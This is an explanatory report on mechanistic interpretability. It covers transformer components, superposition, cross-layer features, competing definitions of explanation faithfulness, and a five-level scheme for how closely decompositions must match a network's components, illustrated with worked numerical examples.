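# How tightly interpretability methods tie their explanations to the original network

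## Neural networks, their parts, and mechanisms that cross between parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers design the training process, but training sets the weights, so nobody writes down the procedure the finished network follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that someone understands a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

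Watching a network's outputs is not enough to learn how it computes them. People do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with simple carries, but a small network that Sharkey and colleagues cite learned to do it with Fourier transforms, and researchers worked that out only afterwards. To find such mechanisms, researchers have to reverse engineer the network, usually in three steps: break it into simpler parts (decomposition), form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses.

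Decomposing the network is the first step in explaining it, and mistakes made there carry over to the later steps. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a researcher can describe every part correctly and still fail to explain the whole if the parts were badly chosen. They also observe that methods differ in how closely the chosen parts must match those of the original network. A close match should make it easy to locate each piece of the explanation in the model, while a looser one leaves more room to follow mechanisms that cross the boundaries between the model's own parts.

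All of this assumes that a network has parts to find. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. If it did, no one could separate it into working units. They concede that believing such mechanisms exist in networks beyond toy size is partly a philosophical commitment.

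### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design, and later interpretability work builds on that description.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers added. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

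A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix of weights, which measures how much of the stream lies along certain directions. It "writes" by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Because reading and writing are linear, a researcher can multiply the writing matrix of one layer by the reading matrix of a later one to see how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, even with many layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

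Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position. The value matrix extracts information from those earlier positions, the head averages it in proportion to those amounts, and the output matrix writes the average into the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

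MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They consist of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron reads one direction of the stream, passes the resulting number through a nonlinear function, and writes the result along another direction. A simple example of such a function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on an input has no effect on anything downstream for that input.

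Neurons, attention heads, MLP layers and weight matrices are components: parts that the architecture itself defines.

### Ablation

Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by removing it and seeing what changes, which is called ablation. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero, and a partial ablation scales it down, for example to half. The part can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. It can also be something that isn't a named component of the architecture, such as one direction in the residual stream or in the space of all the weights.

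An ablation measures a component's effect on the inputs tested. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network with one mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it should change the output only where the network uses that fact. They add that the mechanism may be spread over several neurons across several layers. In that case, ablating a single component would not remove it cleanly.

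Backup parts can also mislead researchers. If either of two heads can do a job, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Under Bushnaq and colleagues' stricter standard, a researcher must be able to remove any combination of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

### Why the architecture's own parts may be the wrong ones

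Early work started with the network's components, borrowing from neuroscience the idea that the single neuron is the basic unit of function. Researchers then found that many neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers have the same problem. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that large components play many unrelated roles across the range of text a model handles.

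Braun and colleagues call a description in terms of neurons perfectly accurate, but they object that it is far too long and that its units mix several functions.

Gauderis and colleagues argue more generally that the basic units of computation are functional rather than architectural. Engineers can often flatten a computation that takes several layers into fewer, or spread a shallow one over more, so the number of layers is an implementation choice. This establishes that the boundaries between functional units need not match those between architectural parts. How often they differ in a trained model is an empirical question. They do not always differ. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers found meaningful circuits in vision models using plain neurons as the parts.

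A mismatch can take several forms, and they call for different remedies.

### One neuron, several concepts

A network can keep track of more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts share a single number *h*. For example, *h* might go up by 1 when a text is in French and down by 1 when it mentions a dog. One later neuron could then detect French by computing ReLU(*h*), and another could detect dogs by computing ReLU(−*h*).

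The scheme fails only for a French text that mentions a dog, because *h* is then 0 and both neurons stay at zero. If each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, this happens once in 10,000 texts. The alternative is to use *h* for French alone and always guess "no dog", which is wrong once in 100 texts. Sharing therefore makes fewer errors as long as the concepts are rare. But it depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear readout of *h* never captures more than half of the variance of either concept, however rare they are.

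The same trick fits three concepts into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is active, at strength *t*, a readout along its own direction gives *t*, and readouts along the other two each give −*t*/2, which ReLU sets to zero. When all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, so no readout can distinguish this case from one in which no concept is active.

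A neuron that responds to several concepts is polysemantic. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but so does a simple rotation. If two neurons each store one concept, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts. The two directions are still at right angles, so rotating back separates them perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions rather than by neuron responses. In superposition there are more concepts than coordinates, so separating them takes a description with more units than the layer has neurons or dimensions.

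### One attention behaviour, several heads

Several attention heads can share one job because their outputs are added together. Suppose a model needs to copy information about the previous token to each position, and three heads that attend to that token supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the signal. Ablating the third head leaves 80% of the signal, which may be enough to keep the model's behavior the same, so a researcher might well conclude that the head is unimportant. The same head may do a different job on other text. The copying mechanism is made up of part of each of the three heads, and no named component of the architecture corresponds to it.

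Another reason to expect mechanisms to span several attention heads is that each head is small. A head often works in a space of only 64 or 128 dimensions, so moving more information than fits there takes more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues report attention behaviours spread across heads in a small language model.

### Several layers: shared work or successive steps

Layers complicate matters further, because the same information can show up in many of them for different reasons. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, mention features that emerge in stages, features that persist in the residual stream, and features that several MLP layers build jointly. (A feature here is a unit that a method learns from the model's activations, usually a direction that is active on few inputs.)

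Persistence, where a feature stays in the residual stream across layers, is the simplest of these mechanisms. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) sketch a circuit in which two features combine into a third and all three persist. Listing the features separately for each layer gives 13 over five layers, because the same three features are counted repeatedly.

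In cross-layer superposition, several layers compute one feature together, each adding a share, and no intermediate result passes between them. Lindsey and colleagues observe that, since layers communicate only by adding to the residual stream, two neighbouring layers can be redrawn as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection from the earlier to the later. If a computation needs only one step, the model can split that step between the branches and leave the extra connection unused. They think this might happen quite naturally when a model has more layers than the computation has steps.

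In a multi-step circuit, by contrast, the later layer reads and transforms an intermediate result that the earlier layer wrote. Two small numerical examples show the difference precisely. In both, the two layers are MLP layers, and *x* is a number already in the residual stream before layer 1.

**Case A (cross-layer superposition).** Layer 1 adds 0.6·ReLU(*x*) to an output direction, and layer 2 adds 0.4·ReLU(*x*) to the same direction. Neither layer uses the other's output. At *x* = 5, the layers contribute 3 and 2, for a total of 5. For every *x*, the total is ReLU(*x*), which a single neuron in one layer could have computed.

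**Case B (multi-step circuit).** Layer 1 writes *m* = ReLU(*x*) to an intermediate direction. Layer 2 reads *m* and writes ReLU(*m* − 1) to the output direction, so it passes on only the amount by which *m* exceeds 1. At *x* = 5, *m* is 5 and the output is 4.

Different kinds of arrangement can produce the same output. If the layers in case A instead wrote 0.6·ReLU(*x* − 1) and 0.4·ReLU(*x* − 1), case A would give the same output as case B for every *x*, with no intermediate result.

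Measuring how much each layer writes does not settle the matter either. Lindsey and colleagues found many features that build up gradually over several layers, but cautioned that one layer might produce the feature and the next might amplify it. For example, suppose layer 1 writes 0.6·ReLU(*x*), and layer 2 reads that and adds two thirds as much, or 0.4·ReLU(*x*). Each layer then writes exactly what it writes in case A. Amplification falls between the two definitions because layer 2 depends on layer 1 but only rescales what it reads.

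### Cutting the path between the layers

To tell these apart, a researcher can cut the path from layer 1 to layer 2 and check whether the behaviour survives. The residual stream is a sum, so the researcher can subtract layer 1's contribution from layer 2's input while leaving it in the stream for later layers and the output.

The outputs at *x* = 5 are as follows.

| | Nothing removed | Layer 1 ablated | Layer 2 ablated | Path from layer 1 to layer 2 cut |
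|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Case B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplification | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Ablating a whole layer lowers the output in every row, so a drop after such an ablation shows only that the layer contributes something. Cutting the path doesn't change the output in case A, eliminates it in case B, and removes only layer 2's share in the amplification case.

The test is harder to run in a real model. Layers pass information about many things at once, and cutting all of it would disturb unrelated computations. The researcher has to remove only the part of layer 1's contribution that concerns the feature at issue, which requires already having a good idea of the feature's direction. Checking a decomposition this way therefore requires having at least part of one already. Transformers also normally rescale the stream before each layer, so removing one contribution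 slightly changes the size of all the others. The result may well be that only part of the behaviour survives.

Demou and colleagues found that the weights of the tool used to find a feature can misrepresent how many layers the feature depends on, which is a good reason to test this by intervention. They trained crosscoders, which describe several layers at once with one shared set of features, on eight layers of each of four language models. They scored how evenly each feature spread over the layers, from 1 (all on one layer) to 8 (equal on all). The average score was above 7 when calculated from the features' output weights, but about 2 when calculated from how much each feature's value changed as they zeroed the layers one at a time in the crosscoder's input. The experiment tests the crosscoder rather than the language model, but a researcher using a crosscoder would be studying its features,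 and most of them depended on fewer layers than their output weights suggested.

Cases A and B are useful for checking any decomposition method because their right answers are known in advance. The shortest correct account of case A has one unit, ReLU(*x*), split 60 to 40 between layers 1 and 2. Case B needs two units, *m* and the output that layer 2 computes from *m*. The single formula ReLU(*x* − 1) also gives case B's output on every input, but it omits *m*.

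## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the model, but they disagree about what has to match. The weakest standard compares only outputs. Stricter standards compare internal activations, the function of each component, or the effects of intervening on the model.

### Outputs and activations

Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. By this standard, the formula ReLU(*x* − 1) is a faithful explanation of case B, even though it omits the intermediate result *m*.

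Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a trained network already contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour. In their view, this explanation consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations, and researchers should try to extract it. They define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the activations that an explanation gives for each layer match the model's own, over some distribution of input data.

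In case B at *x* = 5, the model holds *m* = 5 after layer 1. An explanation of the circuit as ReLU(*x* − 1), computed in one step at layer 2, has no value corresponding to *m* at that point, so it fails.

An explanation's faithfulness also depends on the data used to test it. Suppose *x* is above 1 in every text a researcher tests. Then the account "layer 1 copies *x*, and layer 2 subtracts 1" matches every activation exactly, even though it leaves out both ReLUs. At *x* = 0.5, the account gives −0.5, while the model gives 0.

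Matching layer by layer is awkward for mechanisms that cross layers. The one-unit account of case A might have the unit write its whole output at layer 1. At *x* = 5, the account would then have a value of 5 at that layer, while the model has only 3. The account passes only if it also records the 60 to 40 split between the layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to want this, since they ask that the stages of an explanation match the model's layers and be "locatable". Their definition therefore includes some traceability.

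### Components

Gauderis and colleagues propose a stricter test, compositional faithfulness, which this report calls component faithfulness. The explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct, within a set tolerance, what each component it covers does. They want to rule out explanations that are true but uninformative, such as describing a component as "a mathematical function".

An explanation can match a network's activations at every layer without containing enough information to rebuild the network's components. For example, three attention heads might supply 50%, 30% and 20% of a signal. An explanation with one unit that writes the whole signal would match the activations after that layer exactly, but nobody could rebuild any of the three heads from it, because it doesn't record how much each one contributes.

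According to Gauderis and colleagues, component faithfulness includes both of the weaker kinds, because correct parts put together give a correct whole. That holds if the reconstruction is exact. If the reconstruction is allowed some error, small errors can grow through the network. For example, if a later layer multiplies its input by 10, an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 1.

The researcher also has to choose which inputs to measure the error on. Suppose a layer writes ReLU(*a*), and a second number *b* in the residual stream always equals *a* in ordinary text. An explanation in which the layer writes ReLU(*b*) reconstructs the layer perfectly on ordinary text. But if a researcher sets *a* to 0 and leaves *b* at 5, the layer writes 0 and the explanation gives 5. To catch this, the researcher has to include interventions in the data. Gauderis and colleagues say the test shows that an explanation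 is causally faithful only when the data include them.

### Two definitions of mechanistic faithfulness

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it produces its outputs by the same mechanism as the model, so that it also responds to interventions as the model does. There are two rival ways to make this precise.

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, test whether a replacement model responds to changes in the same way as the original. In the replacement model, learned parts that are easier to interpret replace some of the original components. The researchers change the value of a feature in the replacement model, make the corresponding change to the original model's activations, and check whether the effects later in the two networks are the same.

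Lucius Bushnaq calls an explanation faithful only if every ablation someone can make in it has the same effect as some change to the original model's weights. A matching change to the activations would be too easy to find, because one can always compute the ablated explanation's output and paste it over the model's activations.

An explanation can be faithful under one of the two definitions but not the other. Suppose a layer multiplies a two-dimensional vector by 5, and the vector stores three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart. A researcher explains the layer with three parts, each of which detects one concept and writes it back five times as strong. As long as only one concept is active at a time, strengthening or weakening that concept changes the layer's output and the explanation's output by the same amount, so the explanation passes a perturbation test.

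According to the explanation, ablating the first part sends the first concept to zero and leaves the other two multiplied by 5. No weight matrix can do this, because the first direction is minus the sum of the other two, so any matrix that multiplies those two by 5 also multiplies the first by 5. The three parts reflect the data that passes through the layer, and by Bushnaq's standard they are not mechanisms of the layer.

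Bushnaq's requirement is still weaker than requiring the mechanisms' weights to sum to the original network's. For a network with three mechanisms, A, B and C, it requires a set of weights for each combination that an ablation can leave: all three mechanisms, any two, or any one. Suppose one weight is 10 in the full network, and 5, 4 and 3 in the networks that keep only A, only B and only C. Every ablation can have its own set of weights, as required, even though 5 + 4 + 3 is 12, not 10. Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into pieces, adds the condition that the pieces sum to the original weights.

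### Common measures and what they miss

Researchers usually report faithfulness as a score. The simplest is top-token agreement, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model rank the same next token first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses the reverse, circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which a subnetwork's answer differs from the full model's. Neither score accounts for confidence. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the explanation gives them 99% and 1%, this still counts as agreement.

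Another common score is the rise in loss when the explanation replaces part of the model. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Averaging the loss can hide large disagreements between the original model and the modified one. If the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 on one text and 0.2 on another, and the modified model gives 0.2 and 0.8, their average losses are identical.

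KL divergence catches this because it compares the whole distribution of predictions. If *P* is the model's distribution over next tokens and *Q* is the explanation's, it is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(token) · ln(*P*(token) / *Q*(token)).

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the example with the swapped probabilities, it is about 0.83 on each text if there are only two possible tokens. But researchers usually average it over a dataset, so a large divergence on one text in a thousand barely changes the average. And because it compares only outputs, ReLU(*x* − 1) would get a perfect score on case B.

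A given loss can also look good or bad depending on the comparison. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 when a layer is ablated and to 2.4 when the explanation replaces that layer. The explanation then avoids 95% of the increase in loss caused by ablation. But if a model trained with a tenth of the compute also reaches 2.4, the explanation recovers only 10% of the pretraining compute. The second figure is usually closer to how good the substitute is as a language model. Both figures are calculated from the loss alone, so they can't show whether the explanation has the right mechanism.

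Perturbation tests do examine the network's internals. A popular one is the interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the model on one input but replaces an intermediate value with the one it takes on another input. In case B, *m* is 5 when *x* = 5 and 3 when *x* = 3. Replacing 5 with 3 should change the output from 4 to 2, and the test checks whether this happens in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's.

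Intervention tests cover only the interventions someone tries. An intervention may also activate pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs, a concern raised in earlier work and discussed by Méloux and colleagues. To swap an intermediate value, the researcher first has to decide where in the network it is.

### Whether there is only one right explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation of a network is unique. Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation would meet the usual criteria, using networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained one of these, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

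They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these subnetworks as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. Each subnetwork had 535.8 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

A search in the other direction started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. It found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

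Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the method started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled subnetwork, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid assignment. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

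## Five levels of constraint on a decomposition

Even a network with six hidden neurons can have tens of thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests, so researchers need a way to choose between them. In May 2026, Gauderis and colleagues proposed choosing the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. They also sorted existing methods into five levels by how closely the parts of an explanation must match the components of the original model. They state both ideas in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, but diagrams of boxes and wires are enough to explain them.

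### A model as a wiring diagram

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI model in two parts. The first is a diagram of boxes joined by wires, which shows what feeds into what. The second assigns each box a function to compute and each wire a type of value to carry. Gauderis and colleagues call the diagram the model's syntax, and what the boxes compute its semantics.

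One diagram can describe many models. Retraining a network changes the functions in the boxes but not the wiring. Two boxes in a row could be two layers of a neural network, or two steps of a probabilistic model if they hold tables of probabilities instead of weights.

The researcher decides how much detail the diagram shows. They can draw a transformer as a single box that turns text into a prediction, a row of boxes with one for each layer, or a diagram with a box for every attention head and neuron.

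To interpret the model, the researcher attaches a human explanation to each box. Gauderis and colleagues require this explanation to match the one the researcher would reach by studying the function the box computes. Otherwise someone might label a box "dog detector" because of where it sits in the diagram, without checking that it detects dogs. Studying the functions without the diagram would also be inadequate, because two networks that reach the same answers in different ways would get the same explanation. In practice, many boxes have no explanation yet.

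### Refinement

Refining a model means redrawing its diagram with different boxes while keeping what it computes. In Tull and colleagues' exact definition, each old box becomes a piece of the new diagram that must compute the same function. For example, a researcher might replace the single box for an MLP layer with thousands of small boxes, one for each feature. The map from old boxes to new pieces is the refinement, *R*.

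Learned replacements are rarely exact, so Gauderis and colleagues allow some error. Let *F* be the function of the whole original model and *F*′ that of the whole refined one. They require *d*(*F*, *F*′) ≤ ε, where *d* is a measure of distance, such as KL divergence, and ε is a tolerance the researcher chooses.

Besides allowing approximation, the relaxed definition requires only the whole model to keep its function, instead of every box.

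Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, distinguish these two requirements. They study when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. The usual test compares the two models on queries, such as what the output is for a given input or after someone sets an intermediate variable by hand. They define a stronger relation, in which each component of the simple model also corresponds to a piece of the detailed model that does the same job. They leave open how often this relation holds in typical cases.

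Exact refinement is a strict form of the stronger relation. If only the whole has to match, the researcher checks just one query, about inputs and outputs.

### The levels

Let *f* be the function of one original component and *f*′ the function of its replacement. The table below describes the five levels. Its last column gives the limits that Gauderis and colleagues list.

| Level | Constraint on *R* | Example | What a researcher misses |
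|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | There is no *R* | Saliency maps | The mechanism: two models with the same function get the same explanation, however differently they compute it |
| Level 1 | *R* is the identity, so the parts are the model's own components | Attention heads | Functional units that cross several components or take up part of one |
| Level 2 | *d*(*f*, *f*′) ≤ ε for every component | Transcoders | Regularities that span components, such as cross-layer superposition |
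| Level 3 | *d*(*F*, *F*′) ≤ ε for the whole model only | Attribution graphs | Which original component a unit belongs to, unless some other property of the model supplies the link |
| Level 4 | *R* is unconstrained | Weight-sparse transformers | Any existing model, because the researcher studies a new one |

Gauderis and colleagues give no row to parameter decomposition.

Case A, in which layers 1 and 2 write 60% and 40% of ReLU(*x*), shows how the levels differ. At Level 0, a researcher learns how strongly the output depends on *x* and nothing about the layers. At Level 1, they find one neuron in each layer. At Level 2, they can replace the inside of each layer with different components, but the replacement for layer 1 still has to write 0.6·ReLU(*x*), so the explanation needs at least two units.

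Level 3 allows the account in which one unit writes all of ReLU(*x*) at layer 1, because the output is still correct. At Level 4, the researcher trains a different network on the same task and hopes that it performs the task with one neuron.

A decomposition that can use one unit for case A can also use one for case B, where doing so is harmful because it leaves out the intermediate result *m*.

Gauderis and colleagues write that regularities spanning components are "structurally excluded" at Level 2. That seems too strong, because they also say that a researcher can refine some parts of a diagram and merge others without losing the trace to the original model. In case A, the researcher could refine each layer separately and then draw one box around the two units that compute ReLU(*x*). Each unit would still belong to a known layer.

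Tull and colleagues point out that parts of a causal model can be merged into one only if they form a proper piece of the diagram. Suppose a unit in layer 2 reads from a unit in layer 1 and feeds a unit in layer 3. Merging the units in layers 1 and 3 would create a part that depends on its own output. This can't happen in cross-layer superposition, because no intermediate result passes between the layers that share the feature. A researcher at Level 2 can therefore still recover such a feature, but has to work out which units belong together.

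The levels also depend on the diagram the researcher starts from. If the whole model is one box, Level 2 and Level 3 are the same condition.

### Traceability is highest at Level 1

Gauderis and colleagues present the levels as a trade-off between finding natural units of computation and tracing them back to the original model.

This describes Levels 1 to 3 fairly well. At Level 1, every part of the explanation is a component, so nothing needs to be traced. At Level 2, a researcher can say which layer a unit belongs to, but usually not which neurons. At Level 3, they may not be able to name even the layer.

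Level 0 puts no constraint on *R* because there is no *R*, and its explanations have no internal parts to trace. A saliency map, for example, connects an output to parts of the input but doesn't show which layer or head was involved. Traceability is therefore absent at Level 0, highest at Level 1, and lower at each level after that.

Level 4 is also a special case, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge. As at Level 1, the parts a researcher finds are real components of the model under study. The trace is missing only if someone wants to apply the findings to a different, existing model.

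### Small errors can add up to a large one

Although the constraints are supposed to weaken from Level 1 to Level 3, an explanation can satisfy Level 2 and fail Level 3 at the same ε, because small errors can grow as they pass through a network.

Suppose *n* components run one after another, and each replacement is wrong by at most ε on any input. Suppose also that a difference of 1 in a component's input never changes its output by more than *K*, which is the component's gain (mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant). After the first component the error is at most ε. The second can multiply that by *K* and adds an error of its own, for a total of at most ε(1 + *K*). After *n* components the error is at most

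ε(1 + *K* + *K*² + … + *K*ⁿ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01, *K* = 1.2 and *n* = 10, this is about 0.26, or 26 times the error allowed in each component. With 30 components it is about 11.8. To keep the total error within 0.01 over ten components, each replacement would have to be accurate to about 0.0004. A gain below 1 keeps the total much smaller. At *K* = 0.8, it stays below 0.05 however many components there are.

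*Divide and Conquer* (Elthakeb, Pilligundla and colleagues, 2019) derives the same sum for networks with weights rounded to save memory. Its final bound is three times as large because the proof is looser than necessary.

In principle, a gain of 1.2 isn't unusual for a transformer layer. An existing error stays in the residual stream, and the layer adds its response to that error. If the layer's output changes by 0.2 for each change of 1 in the stream, the combined gain can be 1.2.

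The bound describes the worst case, in which all the errors push in the same direction. If the errors in the ten-component example were random and independent, with a typical size of 0.01, the typical final error would be about 0.09. But the bound also assumes that each replacement is accurate on the slightly wrong inputs it gets from earlier replacements, and training a replacement only on the original model's activations doesn't guarantee this.

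Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three ways to test replaced MLP layers, and these separate a layer's own error from the accumulated one:

- In a single-layer test, they replace one MLP layer and leave the others alone.
- In a clean-input test, they replace all of them, but each replacement reads the residual stream as the original model computed it.
- In an error-propagating test, each replacement reads a stream that already contains the errors of earlier ones.

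If every replacement were perfectly faithful, all three tests would give similar results. Suppose instead that a model has ten layers, each of which increases the stream's value by 20%, and that every replacement writes 0.01 too much. The final error is then at most 0.05 in the single-layer test, 0.10 in the clean-input test and 0.26 in the error-propagating test. The single-layer test is closest to the condition for Level 2, and the error-propagating test is closest to Level 3.

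### How much errors grow in practice

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, using a small transformer they trained to solve 2-SAT logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten clauses, each requiring at least one of two conditions to hold. The model has to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all ten.

The explanation treats the model as a program with three steps, each matched to one part of the network. The first step reads the clauses, the second tests possible solutions, and the third checks whether any of them worked. The first step was then deliberately damaged by giving each clause a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one.

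Two tests compared the program with the model. In the component test, each step started from the model's own state. In the prefix test, the program ran from the beginning, so mistakes carried over into later steps. The percentages are the share of inputs on which the program and the model disagreed after each step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test, original program | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
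| Component test, damaged program | 9.4% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix test, original program | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Prefix test, damaged program | 9.6% | 21.2% | 3.2% |

The component test showed the damage only at the step where it occurred. The prefix test showed it in the later steps too.

The component errors also overstated the error in the final answers. They add up to a worst case of 28% for the damaged program, but the final answers disagreed on only 3.2% of inputs. The last step depends only on whether any solution-testing neuron is active enough, so a mistake in one of them often doesn't change the answer.

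Palumbo and colleagues prove a general worst-case bound. If each step disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of inputs, then the first *i* steps combined disagree with it on at most a share *i*ε. At ε = 1%, the bound reaches 100% after 100 steps and no longer limits the disagreement.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports a test on two pairs of much larger language models, one pair with 28 layers and the other with 64. The researchers trained adapters, which are learned stand-ins for a model's layers, and swapped in the first few, the last few, or just one. The output always diverged less from the original model's than when they swapped in all the adapters, and the divergence fell steadily as they used fewer. Later adapters therefore didn't seem to be cancelling out mistakes made by earlier ones, so the error in the final output was a fair guide to the error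 inside the model.

Another approach stops errors from building up. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced the MLP layers in 16 blocks of an image generator with transcoders. For each input they analysed, they stored each transcoder's error and added it back, so the altered model's output was identical to the original's on that input. However, the stored errors are then part of the computation, and no feature explains them.

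A guarantee has to account for the worst case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes attempts to prove minimum levels of accuracy for one-layer transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. Understanding the mechanism shortened the proofs, but compounding errors with no structure to exploit were a key obstacle.

Refining the same model repeatedly is less of a problem. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proposes a measure under which two successive maps with errors *e* and *e*′ have a combined error of at most *e* + *e*′.

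### Description length

The levels restrict which decompositions a researcher may consider, but many can still satisfy the same restriction. To choose among them, Gauderis and colleagues use minimum description length, a principle from statistics. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that needs the fewest total bits to describe the model and correct its predictions to match the data.

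Gauderis and colleagues treat the network's function as the data and the explanation as the model. The length of the explanation is its complexity, and the length of the corrections measures how unfaithful it is. Researchers know the network's function exactly, so there is no noise to allow for. The researcher therefore sets a minimum standard of faithfulness and looks for the simplest explanation that meets it, rather than trading faithfulness against simplicity.

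How long an explanation has to be depends on who is reading it, which makes it hard to measure. Gauderis and colleagues replace it with the sum of two costs:

- **Representation complexity** is the number of bits needed to write down the wiring diagram and the function in each box. A computer can calculate it.
- **Interpretation complexity** is the number of bits needed to state how those functions translate into human terms. It depends on how far the functions are from concepts the reader already has.

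The diagram, the functions and the translation are enough to work out the explanation, so the sum is an upper bound on the length of its shortest statement.

Refinement can lower one cost and raise the other. For example, it might replace parts that a person can read off linearly with fewer, nonlinear parts that are harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion says that a refinement which shortens the representation improves the explanation only if

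decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity.

A refinement that saves 80 bits of representation but adds 100 bits of interpretation increases the sum by 20 bits. The criterion is the definition rearranged to show when the new sum is no larger than the old one.

It is also a statement about the bound. An exact refinement leaves the model's overall function unchanged, and the criterion assumes the same translation into human terms before and after. The explanation of the overall function and its shortest possible description therefore stay the same. Only the description that goes through the parts gets shorter, which is still useful because researchers want to understand the parts.

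### A classifier in bits

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate representation complexity with a small linear model that identifies an animal and its colour. It has 64 input features and four outputs, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire.

The simplest diagram has one box, which holds a matrix of 4 × 64 = 256 weights. The box and its input and output wires make three elements, so the diagram takes 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 bits.

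The second diagram has three boxes. The first compresses 32 of the features into four hidden values, using 128 weights. An animal box reads those four values, using 8 weights. A colour box reads the same four values and the other 32 features, using 72 weights. The diagram now has 208 weights and a combined count of ten boxes and wires, so the total is 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 bits.

In the trained model, the colour decision doesn't depend on the animal pathway, because the connection from the hidden values to the colour box has no effect. This diagram includes that connection, which makes the decision look dependent. The refinement removes it, so the two mechanisms are visibly separate. This saves 8 weights and one wire, or 80 bits, and brings the total down to 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 bits. Gauderis and colleagues judge that the separation doesn't make the parts harder to interpret, so the refinement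 meets the parsimony criterion.

They say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than the direction of the change. This is right for the last step, which removes both weights and a wire and so saves bits whatever the assignment. The comparison with the single matrix depends more on the exact numbers. If each box or wire took more than about 75 bits, the single matrix would have a shorter description than the refined diagram, even though it shows none of the structure.

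Under the same scoring, another step would also reduce the total number of bits, though Gauderis and colleagues don't take it. The model is linear, so one matrix of 2 × 32 weights can replace both the compressing box and the animal box. That leaves 128 weights, which take 1,024 bits, and seven boxes and wires, which take 112, for a total of 1,136 bits. The outputs are still exactly right, but the decomposition no longer includes the four hidden values.

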